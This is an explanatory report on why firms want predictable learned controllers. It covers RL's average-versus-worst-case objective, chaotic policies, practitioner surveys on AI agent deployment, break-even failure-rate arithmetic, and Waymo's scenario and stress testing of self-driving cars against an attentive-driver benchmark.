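# Predictability as a requirement for deploying learned controllers, and the evidence firms accept for it

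## Learned controllers and what it means for one to be predictable

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how long a traffic light stays green, or how much power a mobile mast puts out. For most of engineering history, people wrote controllers as explicit rules. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training. Today it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted during training. Learned controllers often score better on average than the rules they would replace, but firms that might put them into cars, mobile networks and robots often care more about predictability. Predictability is how well people can forecast, before and during deployment, what a system will do, within what limits, and when it will fail. It covers several properties, and a system can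 have one without the others.

### The control loop

A home thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heater on or off. The room warms or cools, and the next measurement reflects the change. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the physical world) as the central concept in control. A boiler on a timer has no such cycle, because it heats for a fixed period regardless of the temperature in the house.

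Feedback lets a controller handle things nobody planned for, such as an open window. But the controller's output also changes its next input, so a small error can compound. This is why control engineers care so much about whether a loop is stable, which in FBSwiki's summary means that bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Stability is easy to judge for a thermostat, because anyone who reads its rule can see why the room drifts only a little above and below the set temperature.

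Traffic lights illustrate the step from rules to learning. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) describes two older methods. Fixed-time control repeats a plan that engineers worked out from past traffic. Actuated control applies a fixed set of logical rules to data from detectors in the road, for instance to hold the green a little longer while cars keep arriving. A learned controller would use the detectors without the fixed rules. The usual way to train one is reinforcement learning (RL), a process of trial and error that takes place mostly in a simulator. At each step the program receives a state (say, the length of the queue in each lane), takes an action (which direction gets the next green, and for how long) and receives a reward, a number that rises when queues shrink. Training shifts the program towards actions that earn more reward over time. The result is a policy, a mapping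 from what the controller observes to the action it takes.

An engineer can look up the rule that kept the actuated light green for forty seconds, but the learned policy contains no such rule. People wrote the reward and the simulator, and training produced the policy's behaviour from them by a process that nobody followed step by step. Anyone can test the policy in one situation, but there are far too many situations to test them all.

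### Average against worst case

RL looks for the policy with the highest value of

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The important symbol is E, the expected value: an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. A disaster enters the sum only in proportion to its probability. Suppose one policy scores 98 on every run, and another scores 100 on ninety-nine runs out of a hundred and zero on the last. The second has the higher average, 99, so RL favours it.

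Heavily penalising failure during training does not guarantee that a learned controller will avoid it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a player must keep a ball bouncing for two minutes. Every tenth of a second the player may hit the ball or leave it alone, and a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, and letting the ball go dead carries a penalty of 1,000. RL found a near-optimal strategy that needed about 48 hits on average, but the ball could still go dead. This could happen because a shortcut that saves one hit and lets the ball go dead once in 10,000 runs adds an expected penalty of only 0.1, less than the penalty of 1 it avoids. A larger penalty for failure lowers the risk at which such a shortcut is worthwhile, but does not rule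 shortcuts out. It can also worsen performance, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that the resulting controller may be "neither safe nor optimal". Their solution is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces a proposed action when a model or rule marks it as unsafe.

Some RL policies may perform very well even in their worst case, but a high average score is no evidence that they do. Someone has to assess the worst case by other means.

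### Four meanings of "predictable"

In the narrowest sense, a controller is predictable if it is repeatable, or deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. A chess program running with fixed settings on one machine can be repeatable even if no opponent can foresee its next move.

Repeatability is also hard to define. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that it is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the input and the behaviour. For example, users can turn off the deliberate randomness in how a language model (the system behind a chatbot) picks words, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that repeated runs can still differ in wording and even in accuracy. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) traces the root cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit,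 and a change in how the software carries out the computation can change the result. A chatbot service is therefore not deterministic if "the input" means only the text of the question, but it may well be if the input also includes the hardware, the software version and the order of the additions.

A safety engineer is more likely to mean boundedness, which requires the system to stay within known limits of speed, force, position or the like, whatever it does. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random when it meets a wall is bounded without being repeatable. It will stay in the living room, but nobody can say where in the room it will be in ten minutes.

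Predictability can also mean that failures happen where they are expected. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A does badly on winding roads and B does badly in fog. C and D depend on both conditions in ways that a simple formula can capture, while E and F fail in patterns that are hard to find, if there are any. If each trip counts as either a success or a failure, a forecaster who knows only the average and gives every trip a 62.5% chance of success will have a mean squared error (the Brier score, where 0 is perfect) of about 0.23 for all six systems. A forecaster who looks at the map can do much better for A, but the map and the weather report hardly help with E and F. A passenger can therefore choose to use A only on straight roads, but has no similar way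 to avoid F's failures. A still lacks boundedness, because knowing that it fails on bends puts no limit on how bad a crash could be.

A forecast of failure can come from outside the system, as with the map, or from the system itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. A system that meets this standard should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, but it could still give a different result on every run.

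In the everyday sense, a controller is predictable if other people and machines can anticipate what it will do, which roboticists call legibility. A car needs to be legible to pedestrians and to the cars behind it. A fixed-time traffic light is about as legible as a machine can be, but it is poor at signalling failure. If a lorry has broken down in the middle of the junction, the light still turns green on schedule and raises no alarm.

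How predictable a system is depends on who is forecasting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines a system's unpredictability as the error of the best forecaster within a given family and a given limit on computing power. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could predict a fully deterministic system perfectly by working out what it would do. Real forecasters have limited computing power and usually cannot find that perfect forecast.

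### Why determinism is not enough

Real forecasters also have imperfect measurements, which is a stronger reason why a deterministic machine may not be predictable. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a trained policy that makes a simulated two-legged figure walk. Policy and simulator were both deterministic, so runs from identical starts would be identical. They changed the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had diverged, and the total reward varied a good deal between runs, although the policy did well on average.

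The standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two runs start a tiny distance d apart, the distance after t steps is roughly d·e^(λt). The gap closes if λ is negative, but if λ is positive it grows exponentially until it is as large as the system's movements allow. Many of the policies that Young and Pugeault tested were chaotic, which means that nearby runs separate exponentially while staying inside a limited region. Such a system is repeatable and bounded, but no real measurement of its starting state is precise enough to forecast its long-run behaviour.

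In a follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured λ at about 0.19 for a humanoid walking policy trained with SAC, a widely used RL algorithm. If this is a rate per control step, an error doubles every 3.6 steps, and an initial error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 48 steps. A sensor a hundred times more accurate would delay this by only 24 steps.

The reward is part of the cause. The standard one for that walking task scores only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so nothing in training constrains what the rest of the body does. Classical controllers, by contrast, can have stability built into their structure. Young and Pugeault trained the policy further with a reward for following one good run in every measured dimension, and λ fell to 0.0034, which lengthens the 48 steps to about 2,700. The walking score did not fall, so for this policy, at least, good performance did not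 require chaos. The fix is less general than their summary of a roughly tenfold improvement suggests. Their figures show reductions of 8 to 56 times for SAC policies, but at most about threefold for policies trained with PPO, another common algorithm, with a slight worsening on one of six tasks.

In the walking figure, small differences compound through the loop, but a tiny change can also flip a single answer from a neural network. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that most changes to a language model's input on the scale of rounding errors disappear, while a few make the model's internal state jump abruptly. These jumps are small, but they matter when two candidate words are almost tied. The team constructed such a tie and moved the numerical form of the input in steps of about one ten-billionth. The winning word changed between neighbouring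 points about 16% of the time. Ordinary prompts usually have a clear winner, so this result describes near-ties, not typical use.

Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a controller good, because a controller that ignores its sensors has it too. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) therefore measures robot policies both by whether the planned movement changes as much as it should when the situation really changes, and by how little it shifts after a small disturbance, compared with the policy's own random variation.

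### Predictable is not the same as good, reliable or safe

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The formal scheme in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives it the same ideal predictability score as a system that always succeeds, so the scheme weighs predictability together with performance, which is how well a system does its task. The six imaginary cars show that systems with the same average performance can have very different prospects for the next trip.

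The literature disagrees about whether predictability is part of reliability, which is consistently correct behaviour over time and under changing conditions. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, drew up definitions for a panel of experts from engineering, medicine, aerospace and defence. They tie predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and separate it from reliability because a system can fail predictably. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, with twelve metrics across the four. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both groups distinguish failing predictably from not failing.

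Safety is separate from predictability because it concerns harm. An industrial press is among the most predictable machines, yet it will crush any hand caught in it. A vacuum cleaner that moves at random is hard to predict but hurts nobody.

Rabanser and colleagues also prefer a system whose failures people can foresee to one that has fewer failures but no pattern to them. This seems too strong as a general rule. It holds when someone or something can act on the prediction. Knowing that a car will fail in fog is very useful to someone who can stay at home or take the wheel, but of little use to someone already on the motorway when the fog comes down.

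One standard way engineers act on it is to limit the operating domain, the set of conditions in which a system may run. The car industry calls this the operational design domain, and it is central to the UN regulation on automated driving, whose adoption UN News (2026) reported in June. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic. For system A, a sensible operating domain would exclude winding roads.

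The baseline controller is the existing one, usually rule-based, whose performance people already know and accept. At a junction, it might be the actuated signal. A fallback controller is a simpler controller, or a safe state, that takes over when a check shows that the learned one is unfit for the situation. Drafting papers for the UN rules, logged by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, use the phrase "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which for a car could mean a controlled stop.

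In advisory mode, a learned controller only proposes actions, which a person or another system carries out, while in closed-loop operation it acts by itself. A learned traffic controller in advisory mode might suggest new signal timings for an engineer to enter by hand. A bad suggestion does no harm as long as the engineer can tell it is bad, which is harder when the policy has no rule the engineer can look up.

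## What firms say they want, and why

A short search, which covered telecoms and robotics but not carmakers, found no survey of how much performance adopters would give up for predictability. Researchers have instead asked engineers how they build and check their systems, which qualities they value and what holds them back, so readers have to infer a preference from the answers. Most of those engineers work on software for offices, banks and shops, not on cars, mobile networks or robots.

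### How teams build AI agents

The largest study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), covers AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that respondents said were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

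| Finding | Comes from | Number of answers or cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% built the agent to raise productivity | Survey | 66 |
| 68% let it take at most 10 steps before a person steps in | Survey | 60 |
| 74% rely on people to check its output | Survey | 31 |
| 38% rank "core technical performance" as their top challenge | Survey | 29 |
| 80% lay down the sequence of tasks in advance | Interviews | 20 |
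| 75% use no formal benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) | Interviews | 20 |
| 70% use a language model as supplied, with no further training | Interviews | 20 |

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It does each step on its own but cannot change the order.

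Another team, whose agent helps with software development, keeps old language models running alongside new ones. Teams fit their prompts and tests to a particular model's behavior, so a more capable new model can still break a working agent. This is about the closest example in the study to a pure preference for predictability, because the team pays to run a model it could replace.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". That may overstate what the agents could do. The teams said they limited steps because of the difficulty of the problem, slow response times and the agents' inconsistent planning. If an agent goes wrong after ten steps, stopping it there gives up no capability. The same teams also wanted the most capable models they could get. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed-source models, and engineers usually tried the strongest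 available and kept whichever did best on their task. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and the step limits may have changed too.

The claim that reliability is the top challenge also has limited support. The 38% is 11 people out of 29, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and "core technical performance" covers scaling, response time and computing costs as well as reliability. A plain-language summary on the conference page for *Measuring Agents in Production* states that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but the study did not compare how well the agents performed. It can show that deployed agents tend to be simple, but not that simple ones work better.

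### Minimum levels, filters and fallbacks

Engineers who work on older kinds of machine learning, which have been in products for longer, describe similar habits. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues recruited 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed them for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). Two worked on autonomous vehicles and the rest on applications such as advertising, banking and chatbots. The title paraphrases a remark by an engineer at a large cloud-computing company.

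Four of the 18 talked about service-level objectives, commitments to a minimum standard of performance. If a system that classifies images has an objective of 95% accuracy and drops to 94%, it counts as broken, regardless of its past accuracy. Ten described releasing a new model in stages, first to a few users and then to more. Five kept an older or simpler model to fall back on, and one of them recalled that the firm had "switched to a less economic model and had to just cut the losses".

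Engineers also put hand-written rules on top of the model. The cloud company had a learned system to allocate computing resources, but fixed rules overrode it for critical customers, and at the start of the COVID pandemic the company reserved capacity for hospitals. A chatbot team blocked any reply that mentioned a time of day, because the model made up opening hours. Such filters accumulate, and an engineer who worked on recommendations thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else would change.

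Several teams also made performance a requirement, moving a new model to the next stage only if it improved a business measure, such as the share of visitors who subscribe. They wanted better results on average and a limit on how bad results could get on the worst days.

In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked more directly what engineers value. They interviewed 15 practitioners at 15 companies, who rated nine qualities from 1 to 5. Correctness rated highest, with eleven 5s and four 4s. The list did not include predictability. The closest quality was robustness, defined as reliable and harmless results on unfamiliar or noisy data, which 12 of the 15 rated 4 or 5. The researchers also showed the list to 50 more practitioners, of whom 43 thought it complete, and added maintainability in response to comments from the others. The absence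 of predictability from the list is weak evidence that it matters little to engineers, because people seldom ask for an item that a questionnaire leaves out, and the study's definition of correctness already includes how reliably a model does its job.

### Mobile networks, traffic lights and robots

For mobile networks, *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025) reports answers from 84 people at network operators. Brown's firm, Heavy Reading, produced it for two software suppliers, Amdocs and RADCOM, which helped write the questions. Asked for the biggest obstacle to using AI to find and fix network faults, 37% chose the complexity of integration and 24% chose "AI model accuracy, explainability, and trust". The second option combines accuracy, which is performance, with trust, so it doesn't show which of the two the operators lacked.

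In the survey behind Amdocs' *Architecting Autonomous Telco Networks*, about 64% of respondents either thought closed-loop automation unlikely or expected it only in two to three years. Yet 47% thought that their fault-finding already ran autonomously for specific uses, with little human oversight. The two figures are consistent if operators will let AI act alone in a narrow operating domain first. Asked how they build trust, with several answers allowed, 58% said they were gradually increasing automation under human oversight, and 55% said they tested the AI's changes on a digital twin, a software replica of the network, before making them.

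Traffic signal control is the clearest case of learned controllers doing well in simulation without being deployed. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no real junction under RL control. They discuss four obstacles: detectors that err or fail, unreliable communication between junctions, the difficulty of checking a policy's decisions against rules and safety requirements, and road users other than cars. They write that regulatory and safety risk is the central issue.

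Cities may be reluctant to use reinforcement learning (RL) for traffic control partly because most research on it covers only private vehicles. Of the 160 papers in an earlier review, only three allowed for anything else, and one of those included pedestrians. Nobody knows how a policy that has never dealt with a pedestrian would perform on a city's streets, so a city that turns it down is not sacrificing performance for predictability. Cities have also accepted controllers whose behaviour varies. SURTRAC, which keeps recalculating its signal timings by optimisation, has run at real junctions. It takes the safety constraints as inputs, so the timings stay within those limits as they change.

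The evidence on robots comes more from researchers than from buyers. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) turns 11 general demands of industry into a checklist of 149 criteria. Papers on learned robot control increasingly mention these demands, but the systems they describe typically meet them only in part, with particular gaps in safety and compliance, real-time performance and integration. A thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), argues that reliability in use is fundamentally different from strong performance in training.

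The systems firms run may be better evidence of what they want than their statements are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), confirmed deployments of RL are concentrated in recommendation, bidding, dispatch and inventory, where ordinary business produces huge amounts of data to learn from. Where data are scarce, the policy has a narrow and heavily constrained set of actions. Often RL only supplies estimates to a conventional optimiser. In one bidding system, engineers used RL to tune the parameters of their existing policy and then deployed only those parameters. Firms seem to prefer bounded behaviour, although the fields where RL is most common are also ones where a single bad decision usually does little harm.

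### Reasons for wanting predictability

Other people and machines have to plan around a controller. In about 90% of American traffic signal systems, a roadside master controller coordinates several junctions and synchronises their clocks. A junction that changes its timings independently can disrupt the signal timing at neighbouring junctions, even if the change helps locally. The software team with the old language models has the same problem, because changing a model can break the prompts and tests that depend on it.

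When a model fails, someone has to find the fault, and tests may not reveal it. An interviewee from an autonomous-vehicle company told Shankar and colleagues about a bug that swapped two variables in the training code. Training accuracy was high and no test caught the bug, but a colleague happened to notice it while reading the code. At another company, a model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Retraining would have meant going through all the training data again, so the engineer instead added a rule, which anyone can read or delete, to match similar spellings.

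Sometimes the law requires an explanation. Practitioners in finance told Wang and colleagues that a bank has to be able to justify freezing a suspicious transaction. One of them also feared being sued if women received lower credit scores than men with similar finances. Liability probably also favours the baseline controller. After a crash, a city can defend its old signal timings as accepted practice, but it would have to justify its own recent decision to install a learned controller.

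Contracts give firms a reason to want predictability, because they often set a minimum and pay nothing extra for exceeding it. Suppose a contract requires a network to be available 95% of the time each month. One controller delivers 96% every month. Another delivers 99% in nine months out of ten and 89% in the tenth. The second has the better average, 98%, but it is the only one that breaches the contract. In Brown's survey, 11% of operators said that monitoring such agreements for private business networks would be their first use of AI in the coming year.

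### The break-even failure rate

The most general reason is that a rare failure can cost more than steady gains earn. Suppose the old controller earns 100 a day. The new one earns 110 on a normal day and loses 3,000 on a day when it fails. If it fails on a fraction p of days, its average daily earnings are

110(1 − p) − 3,000p = 110 − 3,110p

This equals 100 when p = 10/3,110, or about 0.32% of days (one day in 311). Over a year, the new controller ends up 540 ahead of the old one if it fails once, and 2,570 behind if it fails twice.

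Firms rarely know p. Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that it is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 2%. Earnings fall linearly as p rises, so expected earnings depend only on the weighted average of those guesses, which is 0.48%. At that rate, the new controller is expected to earn about 95 a day. The firm should keep the old one, even though its engineers think the new one is probably better. This conclusion doesn't depend on disliking risk or valuing predictability for its own sake, so part of the "preference for predictability" is ordinary expected value under an unknown failure rate. A 100-day trial without failures would not settle the matter, because a controller that fails at twice the break-even rate has about an even chance of passing it, and low failure rates take far longer to demonstrate.

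Predictability also lets a firm act on forecasts, a benefit this sum leaves out. Suppose the new controller fails on 1% of days, three times the break-even rate, and those are exactly the foggy days. If it runs every day, it earns 78.90 on average. If the firm uses the weather forecast to switch to the old controller in fog, the average rises to 109.90, assuming the forecast is always right and switching is free. If the firm instead cut the failure rate to 0.1% but couldn't predict the failures, the average would be only 106.89.

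Some firms have reason to be more cautious than averages alone would justify. A loss of 3,000 might bankrupt a small company, and a regulator might withdraw a permit after one crash. Copies of the same policy can also fail together. If a thousand junctions use the same policy, a flaw in it may show up at all of them on the same snowy morning.

### Evidence against the premise

Most of the agent builders in Pan and colleagues' survey wanted to raise productivity, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Among those who had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. A firm that valued predictability above everything else would presumably have kept the ordinary software.

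The break-even sum helps explain why productivity can come first when mistakes cost little. Almost all of these agents (92.5%) serve people rather than other software, and many of those people can catch a mistake before it does harm. If a failure day costs 50 instead of 3,000, the new controller in the example breaks even at a failure rate of 6.25%, about twenty times higher than before.

Some practitioners rank speed above correctness. One told Wang and colleagues that more than 30% of users give up when a search takes longer than a second. Another, who worked on recommendations, preferred small, cheap models with acceptable accuracy. The 50 survey respondents agreed that speed and cost limit correctness in real-time systems, with an average score of 4.16 out of 5. However, they were rating statements the researchers had written, and none of the eight findings scored low enough to count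 as controversial, so some of the agreement may be politeness. These results count against the idea that firms always put correct behaviour first. But a one-second limit is also a bound, and these firms give up average accuracy to stay within it, which partly fits the premise that firms want predictability.

There is clearer evidence that firms will give up only so much for trustworthy behaviour. Practitioners in *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) said the obstacles to making their systems more trustworthy included an unacceptable drop in performance and the time needed. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees liked the structure of established safety-engineering methods but found them hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Even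 the manager from an autonomous-vehicle company in Shankar and colleagues' study said the most important measure of performance was the rate of experimentation. That is a goal for development, though, and the same company tested its software against set scenarios before release.

In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) sorted 357 questions about deploying RL from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The most popular topic was the environment, meaning the simulated or real setting in which the policy acts, and the hardest was communication between parts of the system. Predictability was not a leading theme, but people use the forum to get their code running rather than to ask about insurers' requirements, and 91 of the questions were about game engines.

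The samples are also self-selected, which could bias the answers in either direction. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks, events for agent builders and an online course, and Shankar and colleagues began with their professors' contacts. People who have put a learned system into service have found its behaviour acceptable. Firms that tried one and rejected it would have the most to say about predictability, but they hardly appear in these studies, apart from some of Brown's network operators.

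## Scenario tests in the car industry

Carmakers are largely missing from those surveys, but some developers of self-driving cars have published the tests their software must pass before a launch. These tests show more directly than the surveys what the firms require. A scenario test puts a system in a specified situation, simulated or staged, and compares the outcome with a criterion set in advance. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the scenario test that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, ran before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test covers emergencies that somebody else causes, such as another driver running a red light and forcing the Waymo car to brake or swerve hard.

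### Building the scenarios

Waymo's engineers list the types of road user, where each one starts and ends up, which manoeuvres each makes, and which signs or lights apply. They systematically combine these into scenarios and discard those that fall outside the operating domain or cannot lead to a collision. They then check the remaining scenarios against crash databases. Police reports contain little about the last seconds before a crash, so the engineers also use recordings of crashes and near misses, along with logs from Waymo's own cars.

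Waymo based its list of test scenarios for San Francisco on an older one for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Its cars, with test drivers on board, met more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds about 50 times as often in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which one pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

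For most scenarios, staff act out the scene on a closed track while a car's sensors record it. They use mannequins where a human would be at risk. Engineers can later shift the recorded positions and speeds to turn a safe pass into a conflict. For scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with trams, they simulate the sensor data. The scored runs all take place in simulation, so engineers can test each new version of the software on the same scenes within a few weeks.

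### What counts as a pass

For each run, Waymo records whether the car hit another road user and estimates the probability of a serious injury. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if that probability is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The San Francisco and Phoenix test had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, sorted by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, the car had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. Good results with vans therefore could not offset bad ones with pedestrians, though a success could still offset a failure within the same group. The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues give no scores for individual groups. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*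 (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the rule, in which the minimum score varies between groups. This later rule is one of twelve criteria for a Waymo release.

Other testers use an absolute standard. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 driving skills of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. To test how it responds when a car cuts in, they extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset and graded each combination of distance and relative speed by how hard the car behind would have to brake. They chose 36 cases of low, medium and high risk and ran each three times. A collision in any run counted as a failure.

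Autoware passed the cut-in test and five others. It failed the unprotected left turn, with collisions in only 2.6% of cases, and the test in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, with collisions in 79%. A pass or fail result alone would not show the difference between those two failures, or that in most of the cut-in cases Autoware avoided a collision by being far more cautious than human drivers.

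### The attentive driver as a benchmark

Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No human drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away now and then. NIEON's reaction time follows a straight line:

reaction time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign to the point where the danger is clear. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of people who were looking at the road. Lowering *a* makes the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

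Once NIEON reacts, its braking builds up within about 0.3 seconds to 8.3 m/s², or 85% of the acceleration of gravity. It then stops from 30 mph in about 12.7 metres, and each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 1.3 metres. The simulator also runs braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and counts the best result of the three manoeuvres, whereas a human would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

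Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied NIEON to real fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Waymo released the study in 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it in April 2026 with the same main figures. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. The researchers then replaced one of the people involved with a simulated Waymo car where the operating domain and vehicle type allowed.

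In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the driver whose mistake had started the conflict, and no collision occurred because the car did not repeat the mistake. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It could do nothing about three rear-end collisions, prevented 20 collisions through ordinary careful driving, and needed an emergency manoeuvre in the other 16 simulations.

| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo | NIEON |
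|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In three of them, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo's car reacted earlier and had the lower injury risk in all six. But a difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to support a general claim about how many crashes the car avoids, and Waymo ran the simulations of its own software.

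NIEON also starts from the Waymo car's speed and position when the conflict began, so it can test the car's reactions but not whether the car should have slowed down earlier. This limitation became a matter of public dispute after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, while an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

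Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objected in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have been more cautious among double-parked cars at drop-off time. Koopman also pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. If Waymo applied its model in the usual way, the imaginary human driver was also going 17 mph, so the comparison cannot show whether that speed was too fast.

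In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model developed by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. ReD simulates a driver who keeps revising expectations about what others will do and can slow down before a conflict arises. It runs automatically, whereas NIEON required people to mark by hand when each surprise began and ended. ReD could address Koopman's objection, but Waymo's announcement gave no results comparing its cars with ReD.

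### Searching for failures

A fixed list allows a fair comparison between one release and the next. To find failures that no engineer has listed, developers can have a program search for them. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, an RL program controls the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's path or the noise in the sensors. It looks for the most likely way to make the car fail. If p(x₁), p(x₂) and so on are the probabilities of what the surroundings do at each step, the program tries to find a crash with the largest possible value of

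p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 paper, reports that reinforcement learning with neural networks was more efficient than an older tree-search method and found failures that were more likely to occur. A crash in which a pedestrian only hesitates, for example, would score as more likely than one that requires the pedestrian to sprint at the car.

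Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid and to rediscover the same few types. They added knowledge about driving to the reward that guides the search and got a wider range of failures. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes two such changes to the reward, one favouring crashes in which the tested car behaved improperly and the other favouring crashes that differ from those already found.

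This kind of search shows that a failure is possible but does not estimate how often the car will crash. Importance sampling can estimate that rate by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Suppose other drivers cut in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000. If the simulator makes them do it in one out of ten, each resulting crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still right on average, but the tester needs far fewer simulated miles. The method in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) learns which moments to concentrate on from training data with the uneventful stretches removed and the critical moments joined together.

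Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to test Autoware in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the rate of human drivers. They also found previously unknown failures, including unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. Researchers use Autoware widely because it is open source, so its crash rate is a poor guide to that of commercial robotaxis.

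### Coverage

No list of test scenarios can contain every situation. Ten variables, such as the lighting, the speed of each car and the distance between them, with only five values each, give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At a minute each, one simulator would take more than 18 years to run them all. Running many simulators at once would help, but each additional variable with five values multiplies the total by five.

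Waymo reduces the number of scenarios by ignoring differences that should not matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five. The engineers also avoid filling the list with scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails. They vary NIEON's reaction time, and if the failure rate in a group of scenarios hardly changes, they add more to that group.

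This makes the comparison with NIEON sharper but puts less emphasis on easy situations, where a learned controller may fail for reasons that would never affect a human. Kusano and colleagues rely on other methods to find such failures, such as rerunning recorded drives with the new software.

Developers also use crash records to argue that their lists are complete enough. Liu and colleagues chose their 14 skills to cover crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. This shows that the list includes the main types, but a single type can include thousands of different crashes.

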